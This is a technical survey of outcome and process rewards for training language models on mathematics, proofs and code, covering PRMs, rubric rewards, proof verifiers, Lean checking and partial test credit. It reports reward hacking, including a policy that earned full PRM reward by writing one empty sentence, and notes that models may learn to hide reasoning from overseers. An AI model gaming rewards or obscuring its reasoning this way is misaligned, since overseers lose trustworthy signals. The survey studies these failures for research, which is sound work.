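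### A claimed separation of n/log n

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims to settle how much step labels help. A learner receives written solutions of n steps, with either a label for the final answer or a label for every step, and has to learn to recognise which solutions reach the right answer. According to the thesis, the learner needs more examples with final-answer labels than with step labels, by a factor of order n/log n. The value of n/log n is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

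The main assumption, which Guo calls chain non-redundancy, is that the class contains two solvers that produce the same distribution of final answers by different intermediate steps. Most realistic classes probably meet this condition.

Even if the claim is true, it does not conflict with the result of Jia and colleagues, for two reasons that Guo gives. That result ignores polynomial factors, so it allows a factor of n/log n, which grows more slowly than n. The tasks also differ, since Guo's learner learns a verifier while the learner in Jia and colleagues' work learns a policy.

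The trouble is that the proof does not establish the factor. For N examples and a class of complexity d, the main text limits the error with step labels to at most

d × n × ln(N/n) / N,

and puts the error with outcome labels at no less than

d × n × ln N / N.

Both expressions contain n, so it cancels in their ratio. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the second is only about 1.5 times the first. The bounds in the appendix are weaker still. They imply only that the error with outcome labels is at least 1/log N times the error with step labels, up to a constant, which would allow outcome labels to do better. The sketch of the lower bound also describes a search that finds a hidden faulty step by repeated halving, with a constant number of samples each time, which would take about log n samples rather than n/log n.

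Guo also reports an experiment on MATH that measured a ratio of 4.8, while the formula predicts about 5.4 for solutions of average length. This is some evidence that step labels make a verifier easier to train, but one ratio at one typical length can't show how the benefit grows with solution length. The extra factor of H that Ren and Xie prove has much better support, at least for learning a policy.

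### Turning verdicts into step rewards

Jia and colleagues also prove that developers can derive a suitable process reward from verdicts. Choose any policy and call it μ. For each step of a solution, estimate how much the step changes the probability that μ, continuing from there, will reach the right answer. This change is the step's advantage. (GRPO's advantage, by contrast, belongs to a whole rollout.)

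Suppose that μ solves the problem about Beth's cookies half the time:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 8 × 12 = 96 cookies | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each | 1.0 | +0.1 |

The advantages add up to 0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the initial chance of 0.5. If the last division had been wrong, its advantage would have been −0.9 and the sum −0.5, which is the final reward of 0 minus the same initial chance. Because the initial chance is the same for every solution, the policy that has the highest total advantage also has the most right answers. The choice of μ doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make the step rewards easier or harder to estimate.

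Jia and colleagues also prove that adding up the chances themselves does not work in general. For example, a route on which μ's chances are 0.2, 0.2 and finally 1 is certain to succeed but has a sum of only 1.4, while a route that stays at 0.9 for three steps has a sum of 2.7 even though it fails one time in ten.

Estimating the chances of success for these step rewards takes extra rollouts from each intermediate point. Like the verifier's verdict, the rewards also don't depend on whether the reasoning is correct. If μ usually answers 6 after writing "4 + 2 = 6", its chance of success might rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the false step would earn +0.3, more than the correct first step in the table. A reward for accuracy should do this, because the step does make the right answer more likely.

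### Right answers and sound steps

*CoT Information* distinguishes two error rates that make the limitation precise. The end-to-end risk is the probability that the final answer is wrong. The chain-of-thought risk is the probability that either the answer or the chain differs from what the true rule would produce. If a model gives the right answer to 95 per cent of prompts but reproduces the whole chain for only 60 per cent, the risks are 5 and 40 per cent. The second is never smaller than the first, so a guarantee for whole chains covers the answers, but a guarantee for answers says nothing about the chains. (The chain-of-thought risk isn't a measure of soundness either, because it counts a different but valid solution as an error.)

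Hanneke and colleagues note that their proof for chain-of-thought supervision gives a guarantee for the whole chain. Their results for end-to-end supervision cover only the last token. Jia and colleagues' theorem covers the expected total reward, which is the policy's accuracy when the reward is zero-one.

Under some conditions, learning to get outcomes right forces a model to learn about steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models that write a thought about a solution before predicting whether its outcome is correct. If the prediction is accurate, the solution offers no shortcut to making it, and the outcome depends closely on the steps, then the thought must contain information about which steps are valid. This guarantee weakens when the outcome depends less closely on the steps.

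A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that half of all solutions are sound and that sound solutions always reach the right answer. The information that a verdict carries about soundness is the uncertainty about the verdict minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows whether the solution is sound:

| Unsound solutions with the right answer | Information about soundness per verdict |
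|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit |
| 20% | 0.61 bits |
| 85% | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

The third row uses the rate from the training set graded in *Right Is Not Enough*. At that rate, a learner would need roughly a dozen verdicts to get as much information about soundness as one verdict gives in the first row. In the last row, sound and unsound solutions receive identical verdicts, so collecting more verdicts cannot help a learner tell them apart.

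## Rewards for sound steps in mathematics

When checking the final answer can't separate sound from unsound reasoning, developers need information about the steps to reward sound reasoning. They usually get it from a process reward model (PRM), a language model trained to score each step of a solution. The quality of a PRM's scores is limited by the quality of its training labels, and a policy trained on those scores may learn to raise them without reasoning any better.

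### Where step labels come from

For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues gave human annotators a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to succeed. They labelled all steps before the mark as correct and the rest as incorrect. They discarded about 20 per cent of the data as unreliable or ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

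For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI collected far more step labels. Human labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unpromising. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Labellers mostly saw solutions with wrong answers that the current process reward model (PRM) had rated highly, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

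Software can label steps without human annotators by having a model continue from a given step several times and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. The step's score may be the fraction that succeed, or the step may count as good if at least one succeeds.

Such labels inherit the weakness of outcome rewards, because they depend only on final answers. Suppose a problem asks how many diagonals a hexagon has. Each of the six corners is an end of three diagonals, and 6 × 3 = 18 counts every diagonal twice, so the answer is 9. A model might continue eight times from each of these first steps:

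| First step | Correct? | Continuations that reach 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Each corner is an end of 3 diagonals | Yes | 5 of 8 |
| A polygon with n sides has n + 3 diagonals | No | 8 of 8 |
| A polygon with n sides has 2n diagonals | No | 1 of 8 |

The rule n + 3 for the number of diagonals in a polygon is wrong for every polygon except the hexagon, but it gets a perfect score because the model only has to add 6 and 3. The correct step scores lower because the model sometimes fails to halve 18. The rule 2n is also false, but one continuation corrects the mistake by starting again, so the step counts as good if one success is enough.

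A language model can also judge the steps directly. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, given the reference solution, to mark each step right or wrong. A step could count as right without following the reference. Model marking is cheaper than human marking, but the labels include the model's mistakes.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* compares process reward models on ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' set of solutions marked by experts. Of two that started from the same seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, the one trained on labels from sampled continuations scored 28.9 and the one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. Their scores were close on the easy GSM8K problems (62.5 and 68.2) but far apart on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems (7.7 and 44.3). The training sets also differed in other ways, so the source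 of the labels may not explain the whole gap.

### From step scores to a reward

A PRM returns one number per step, while GRPO expects one number per rollout. Suppose that the four steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9:

| Rule for combining the scores | Reward |
|---|---|
| Product | 0.31 |
| Lowest score | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.79 |
| Last score | 0.90 |

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) use the lowest step score from a process reward model (PRM) trained to find the first error, and the last step score from a PRM trained to estimate the chance of success.

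Each rule lets the policy raise its reward without reasoning better. Multiplying the step scores favors shorter solutions, since five steps that score 0.95 each get a reward of 0.77 and twenty such steps get 0.36. Averaging the scores lets the policy offset a bad step by adding safe ones.

Lin and colleagues keep the scores separate. Their training objective is the sum of a term for the final answer and a term for the steps. The answer term makes a whole response more likely if its answer is right and less likely if its answer is wrong, and the step term does the same for each step according to the judge's mark. A correct first step therefore gets some credit even when the solution fails. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 53.4 to 63.2 per cent.

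### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of outcome-based and process-based supervision, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. In the outcome-based version, the model sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated this for several rounds. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. Each model then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

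The trace error below is the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain at least one wrong step. The outcome reward model learned only from whether final answers were right, while the process reward model (PRM) learned from human labels of the steps.

| Policy trained on | Selection by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
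| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar final-answer errors, but the model trained on final answers made more mistakes on the way to correct answers. The trace figures are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 if both raters had to confirm an error, and 31.7 if one were enough. The process-based policies also learned from good examples rather than from rewards for steps. Only the last two rows compare an outcome reward model with a PRM under the same conditions, and the difference between them is well within the noise.

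The outcome reward model agreed more closely with human step labels than with answer labels, even though it was trained on the latter. This may be because detecting mistakes is the best way to predict whether a GSM8K answer will be right. Uesato and colleagues warn that the agreement may not hold for other datasets. On GSM8K, it made the learned model a better training signal than the verdict on the final answer. Without human-written solutions, training the policy on the outcome reward model's scores lowered the trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent.

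Lightman and colleagues used the harder MATH problems and many more step labels. They tested reward models by selection, without training a policy by reinforcement learning. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, the reward model picked one, and software checked its final answer. Selection with their best PRM solved 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out problems, which became MATH-500. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 for an outcome reward model and 61.3 for a majority vote.

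The team had trained those two reward models on different solutions, so it also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large PRM replaced the human labellers and labelled one set of solutions in two ways, either marking each step up to the first mistake or giving the whole solution a single label. A third set of labels came from checking the final answers. When reward models trained on each set of labels chose among 500 solutions per problem, those trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data, and those trained on answer checks did worst. Whole-solution labels worked better than answer checks because the large PRM can label a solution wrong when its answer is right but its reasoning is not.

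Lightman and colleagues caution that MATH may exaggerate this weakness of answer checks, and consider the whole-solution marks the fairer baseline. The step marks beat that baseline too. But software graded every selected solution by its final answer, so the experiment showed that step marks help find right answers but did not measure whether the selected solutions were sound.

In ProcessBench, correct answers with a wrong step were far rarer on GSM8K than on MATH, which helps reconcile the results of 2022 and 2023. On easy problems, checking the final answer reveals nearly as much about the reasoning as grading the whole solution, so step labels add less information.

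### Training a policy on step scores

A reward model used to rank finished solutions selects only from a fixed set. A policy trained on the model's scores keeps generating new solutions, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely regardless of why they scored well.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only a PRM's scores as the reward. With a Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. With a Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which scored well because that PRM checks for wrong steps and the sentence contains none.

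To find out what the Skywork PRM had rewarded, they took the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME and had them rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43 per cent. Rephrasing ordinary solutions usually changed the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by less than 0.1, so the drop is probably not just a side effect of rewording. The other 57 per cent remained after rephrasing, but it didn't reflect better problem-solving either, since accuracy stayed near zero. AIME problems are far too hard for so small a model, so it had little chance of raising its score through correct reasoning.

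Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained on easier problems and still found a collapse. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the product of the step scores as its only reward solved 31.2 per cent of GSM8K. In a separate run, the same model trained on final answers solved 71.1 per cent. On hard problems, the PRM used in training gave the first model's responses an average of 0.51, while a different PRM gave them 0.03, so the policy had adapted to the quirks of one scorer. A seven-billion-parameter model did not collapse, solving 92.0 per cent when trained on step scores and 92.3 per cent when trained on final answers.

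Step rewards can also raise accuracy without making the reasoning sounder. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarded a 0.5-billion-parameter model for the share of its steps that matched calculations in the GSM8K reference solution. It solved 63.7 per cent of the test problems, compared with 53.8 per cent for a model rewarded only for final answers. But on a sample of 45 questions, 22 per cent of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40 per cent for the other model. These figures come from the paper's table and contradict its abstract, which reports that step rewards made the reasoning more valid. The step-rewarded solutions were also much longer and more often contradicted themselves. With a mix of nine parts step reward and one part answer reward, 60 per cent of solutions were well formed, and the model still solved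 61.1 per cent of the test problems. The sample is small, but the poor result for step rewards alone is plausible, because each matching calculation earned credit whether or not the solution was coherent.

Rewarding visible reasoning can also make it less informative to people who oversee the model, because the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its reward.

### Keeping the final answer in charge

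A policy can't earn reward for an empty sentence if the step score counts only when the final answer is right. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the step score by the zero-one outcome reward. The penalty that Ding and colleagues tested is the version in which the step score is also zero or one, so a flawed solution with a right answer gets the same reward as a wrong answer. This targets such flawed solutions directly, but the policy still learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails.

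Agrawal and colleagues use step scores for exactly those groups. If some rollouts are right and some are wrong, their method is identical to ordinary GRPO. If all of them fail, each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the rollout. The method then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Take two failed rollouts of three steps each:

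| Rollout | Step scores | Sums | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 | +2.00, +0.52, −0.79 |
| B | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.30, −0.63, −0.79 |

Training makes the promising start of A more likely, although both rollouts earned a zero. A proof in the paper shows that the advantages don't change if a stylistic habit adds the same amount to all the sums in a group or multiplies them all by the same factor. This rules out some ways of gaming the scores, but not padding, since adding harmless steps to a rollout increases the sums for everything before them.

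The gate accounts for much of the protection. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product, only when all rollouts fail | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| Sums of step scores, always | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| Sums, only when all rollouts fail | 72.1% | 41.6% |

The paper reports that its method improves average accuracy by about 20 per cent for this model and 12 per cent for the larger one. Those figures are averages of the relative gains on six benchmarks, and one or two with low scores dominate them. Average accuracy rose by about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively.

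*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM only to find the first error in a failed rollout. Of 3,000 failed rollouts, 88 per cent contained at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34 per cent of the steps on average. On eight of the 30 questions in the 2025 AIME, a model that had failed all 32 attempts succeeded at least once when it continued from one of its own correct openings. However, it had up to 1,024 continuations per question, so some of these successes may come from the larger number of attempts.

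Their reward is 1 for every token of a correct rollout, α for the tokens before the first error in a failed one, and 0 for the rest. The method subtracts the group's average and does not divide by the standard deviation. With α = 0.5, one correct rollout, and three failures that each go wrong halfway through, the advantages are:

| Tokens | Verdict only | With credit for the opening |
|---|---|---|
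| Correct rollout | +0.75 | +0.56 |
| Failed rollouts, before the first error | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| Failed rollouts, from the first error on | −0.25 | −0.44 |

If all four rollouts fail, the openings get +0.25 and the rest −0.25, so the policy can still learn. If most rollouts succeed, the group average may exceed α, turning the credit into a penalty. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues therefore set any negative advantage of a correct opening to zero. They report better accuracy than with final-answer rewards, both for single attempts and pass@k.

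Both methods make better use of failed rollouts, but neither examines a rollout that reaches the right answer, so "4 + 2 = 6" still earns the full reward for the problem about Beth's cookies.

### Rubrics for each problem

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* does examine such rollouts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote criteria for each training problem, such as checking a condition before dividing or proving a pattern found in a few cases. The criteria had to allow for any valid method. Gemini then used them to score sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a four-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the scores. This smaller model served as the reward model, so Gemini wasn't needed while the policy trained.

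With the rubric, the reward model scored 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect, at finding solutions that had correct answers but flawed reasoning. A general PRM scored 0.38, and a model that had only a description of common flaws scored 0.55. Of the solutions to which the model with the rubric gave full marks, 17.6 per cent were still flawed, compared with 98.2 per cent of those to which it gave zero.

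The paper trained two copies of the same four-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps, one on final answers and the other on rubric scores. Given 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the first policy produced at least one solution with a correct answer and correct reasoning for 26.7 per cent of problems, and the second for 62.6 per cent. Counting answers alone, the shares were about 58 and 84 per cent. With rubric rewards, jumps to an underived result fell from 175 to 50, but harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the policy wrote longer solutions with more room for slips.

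Gemini wrote the rubrics, produced the training scores and judged the final solutions, so the policy may have learned to write solutions that Gemini scores highly. Human annotators checked a sample of Gemini's verdicts and found no bias towards the rubric-trained policy, which makes this less likely. The paper did not test Gemini as a scorer without the rubrics, so it is unclear how much they contributed. As with CoT-Pass@K, a judge's occasional mistakes over 1,024 attempts also inflate the results, though they would do so for both policies.

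### A trained proof verifier and a check on it

Rubrics of this kind still accompany problems with a known answer. For proofs, the argument is the only thing to grade. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Human experts scored a first set of proofs. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

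1 − |s′ − s|.

Like a reward for final answers, this reward can go to a correct result with faulty reasoning behind it. A verifier could correctly give a flawed proof a zero but cite an error that isn't there. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this judgement raised the average quality of its analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 and left the accuracy of the verifier's scores unchanged.

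The policy that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The self-assessment score depends on how close the policy's own score comes to the verifier's and on whether the problems it lists are real. If the lists are accurate, the possible rewards include:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
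|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy receives some reward for admitting that its proof failed, but none for claiming that a failed proof is correct. A correct proof earns far more than an admitted failure, so the policy does best if it finds and fixes its errors before submitting.

As the policy improved, its errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, software labelled new proofs without human help. It ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check the reported problems. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, the proof received a 1.

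With a lot of computation at test time, the finished system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. The system searched until a proof passed 64 verifications or it had completed 16 rounds of revision. If the verifier had a 90 per cent chance of missing a flaw on each check, independently of the others, the flaw would survive all 64 about once in 850 cases, but a kind of flaw it never recognises would always survive.

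### Step checking from answer labels

A model can learn to check steps without receiving step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, the models that reasoned in writing before predicting a solution's outcome also marked each step as right or wrong. The reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step marks. A model that finds the wrong step will usually predict the outcome correctly, so training also reinforces careful checking.

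A four-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 labelled solutions improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. It beat every trained process reward model in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters that scored 78.3, but not o1-mini, which scored 87.9 without special training. Two older methods that also learn from outcomes, but without written reasoning, scored below 29 with the same number of examples. The result is consistent with a surprising 2022 finding that a model trained to predict GSM8K answers agreed with human step labels.

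In the paper's tests on models that work as agents, where a poor step often does no lasting harm, the method raised accuracy in finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. The tests also use fixed solutions, and doing well on them doesn't guarantee that a checker will hold up when a policy is trained against it. The Qwen PRM that rewarded an empty sentence had resisted an earlier attack in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of text that would inflate its scores.

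### Formal proofs

Formal proofs in Lean need no trained scorer. This theorem states that the sum of two odd integers is even:

```lean
theorem sum_of_odds (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement, and the other three are the proof. In the proof, a is 2m + 1, b is 2n + 1, and a + b is twice m + n + 1. The command `omega` checks the arithmetic. If a model wrote `m + n` instead of `m + n + 1` in the last line, the arithmetic would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

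Lean's kernel, a small program within Lean, checks that the finished proof establishes the statement. A zero-one reward for passing this check also rewards sound steps, because a proof passes only if every inference in it is valid. A model can still write mistaken reasoning before the proof, just as it can before writing code. A reward of zero also still applies to the whole attempt.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) emphasises that the kernel certifies only the formal statement. It can't establish that this statement matches the original problem. Some mismatches come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A variable meant to be a positive whole number can also be zero unless the statement rules that out.

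A mistake in the statement can make a problem too easy or impossible. In one case, a translator wanted N to be the shortest period of a sequence and wrote that no smaller number is a period. But zero is trivially a period of every sequence, so the assumption is contradictory and anything can be proved from it. A model could earn the reward without solving the intended problem. In another case, the source swapped two variables in the solution of an equation, which made the statement false, so every honest attempt would earn zero.

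Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, software could prove that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. The number of warnings doesn't give an error rate, because many versions share the same problems and some warnings are false alarms. Such checks also miss statements that are consistent and provable but differ in meaning from the original.

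The software around the kernel can also fail. In older versions of Lean, a bug in a search command could make a proof appear to succeed even though the kernel had never checked it. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. A problem file may also contain an axiom that assumes what the model is supposed to prove. The Lean community has since released a stricter checker, which allows only a short list of axioms and blocks unsafe commands.

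If a model wrote a proof of ten million lines, the kernel could check every inference, though a person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need almost a year to finish it. People would have much less to check, namely that the theorem is stated as intended, that the definitions behind it are the usual ones, and that the proof adds no axioms of its own.

Many mathematicians would read the formal statement of a famous conjecture, but a training run may need tens of thousands of such statements, most of which no mathematician will read. Models can translate mathematics into formal statements, but they make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements before trying to prove them, and about 15 per cent of the answers it accepts are wrong.

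## Rewards for partly correct programs

On a hard problem, every program that a policy writes may fail at least one test. An all-or-nothing reward then gives the whole group zeros, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. The sandbox also records which tests each program passed and whether it ran at all. Developers can use that record to give partial credit, which provides a training signal but may teach the policy the wrong thing.

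### Eight programs and ten tests

Suppose a problem asks how many pairs of numbers in a list add up to zero. Five of the ten tests are short lists without such a pair, so the answer is 0. Three are short lists with such pairs, and two are lists so long that a program checking every pair of numbers runs out of time. Both long lists and two of the three short lists with such pairs contain repeated numbers.

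A policy writes eight programs, and all of them fail. One way to score them is the fraction of tests passed. Another is a staged reward such as the one that Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use. A program earns 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. Passing tests adds up to 0.4 more, in proportion to the fraction passed. GRPO would compute these advantages:

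| Program | Tests passed | All or nothing | Fraction passed | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares every pair, too slow for long lists | 8 | 0 | +1.60 | +1.11 |
| Fast, but miscounts repeated numbers | 6 | 0 | +0.96 | +0.86 |
| Prints 0 whatever the list (two programs) | 5 | 0 | +0.64 | +0.73 |
| Fast, but starts the count at 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.96 | +0.10 |
| Fast, but never prints the count | 0 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.54 |
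| Crashes on an undefined name | 0 | 0 | −0.96 | −1.18 |
| Lacks a colon and does not parse | 0 | 0 | −0.96 | −1.81 |

The program that starts its count at 1 is one token away from being correct, but all its answers are one too high, so it passes no test. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed therefore discourages it as strongly as the program that doesn't parse, and encourages the two programs that ignore the list. The staged reward is less harsh on it but still ranks it well below the program that prints 0.

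Partly correct programs still get credit after the policy has found a solution. If a correct program replaced the one missing a colon, the all-or-nothing reward would give it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If the reward were the fraction of tests passed, the correct program would get +1.58, the slow one +1.03, and the programs that print 0 would still get +0.21.

### Many easy tests

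A larger test suite can make the fraction less informative. If someone added 90 more lists without a matching pair, the programs that print 0 would pass 95 of 100 tests, while the near miss would still pass none. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the extra tests would not change the reward for any of these programs.

Real test suites are often this lopsided. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, had the model Qwen3-8B write programs for TACO, a collection of programming problems, and called a test easy if more than 80 per cent of the programs passed it. For 53 per cent of the problems, more than 90 per cent of the tests were easy. The figures for two other collections were 58 and 57 per cent. Tests of medium difficulty also became easier during training.

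A test that every program passes does no harm, because it adds the same amount to every reward and GRPO subtracts the mean. Large blocks of similar tests that most programs pass and some fail are a problem, because a program can gain more reward by passing another twenty of them than by passing the one test that no other program passes.

Partial reward can also rise without the policy succeeding any more often. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a simple example outside programming, in which a model had to write a particular string and earned more reward the fewer edits its output needed to match it. One model's average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never produced the exact string.

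### No reliable gain from the fraction passed

Li and colleagues compared the fraction passed with the all-or-nothing reward in otherwise identical training runs. They used 3,521 training problems, 16 programs per problem in each group, and 403 test problems. Besides GRPO they tried RLOO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the mean of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The results on the test problems were:

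| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all or nothing | Pass@1, fraction | Pass@16, all or nothing | Pass@16, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the first of these comparisons, rewarding the fraction of tests passed sped up early learning, but the advantage later disappeared. With 16 attempts per problem, this reward did worse than the all-or-nothing reward in all four comparisons. Giving harder tests more weight made no significant difference, nor did switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training.

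The fraction did provide more varied rewards. In groups whose rewards were not all the same, 47.2 per cent of programs scored between 0 and 1. To find out what the policy learned from these scores, Li and colleagues took 392 problems where every program in the group had failed but a stronger model could write a correct one. After one small training update, the policy was hardly more likely to write the correct program. When they applied the update from each failed program separately, some updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so they largely cancelled out.

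This test follows only one correct program per problem, so it could miss progress towards a different solution. In a second analysis, DeepSeek-R1 compared the failed programs with the correct one and sorted them into near misses and programs with a deeper fault, such as an algorithm that was wrong or far too slow. Both kinds appeared in 318 groups. In 36.5 per cent of these, the best-scoring program with a deeper fault passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss. In 57.4 per cent of all 392 groups, training would have encouraged at least one program with a deeper fault while discouraging a near miss.

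With GPT-5.4 as the judge and the same instructions, the two figures fell to 28.8 and 23.0 per cent. The conflict therefore seems real, but its frequency depends heavily on the judge and also on how slow programs are classified. One task was to replace each number in a grid by the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. A program that relied on dividing very large whole numbers passed 84 per cent of the tests before it ran out of time. Li and colleagues count it as harmful because its method cannot be patched into an efficient one, but the program does at least reflect a correct understanding of the task.

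### Reweighting the tests

Wang and colleagues report gains from partial credit with a method called VeRPO, which corrects for the number of easy tests. If a share ρ of the policy's programs pass a test, the weight of that test is approximately

e^(−2ρ) / (number of tests with a similar ρ).

The numerator favours tests that few programs pass, and the denominator stops a large block of similar tests from dominating. In one of their examples, a problem has 100 easy tests (ρ = 0.95) and 10 hard ones (ρ = 0.20). Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones:

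| Score | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Weighted by difficulty and number | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Only the last score puts B ahead. B's lead is less clearly deserved than the example suggests, because B fails half of the easy tests. No weighting of the tests can reward a nearly correct program that passes none of them, such as the one that starts its count at 1.

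VeRPO adds the advantage from these weighted scores to a separate advantage for passing every test. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with it on 7,436 problems. When the model had one attempt per problem, average accuracy was 1.26 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. When it could make up to four attempts and see the test results in between, the gain was 3.12 points. The largest gain was on problems from the competition site Codeforces, where they also tested parts of the method separately:

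| Reward, with up to four attempts | Accuracy on Codeforces problems |
|---|---|
| All or nothing, ordinary GRPO | 31.6% |
| Fraction passed | 29.4% |
| Tests weighted by difficulty only | 35.2% |
| Tests weighted by difficulty and number | 37.6% |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 34.7% |
| VeRPO with the plain fraction as partial credit | 35.8% |
| VeRPO | 40.4% |

VeRPO also reduces the reward for each extra attempt. Without any partial credit, it reaches 34.7 per cent accuracy, so this reduction and any other differences from ordinary GRPO account for about a third of the gain. Adding the plain fraction of tests passed raises accuracy by only one more point, while the corrected weights raise it by nearly six.

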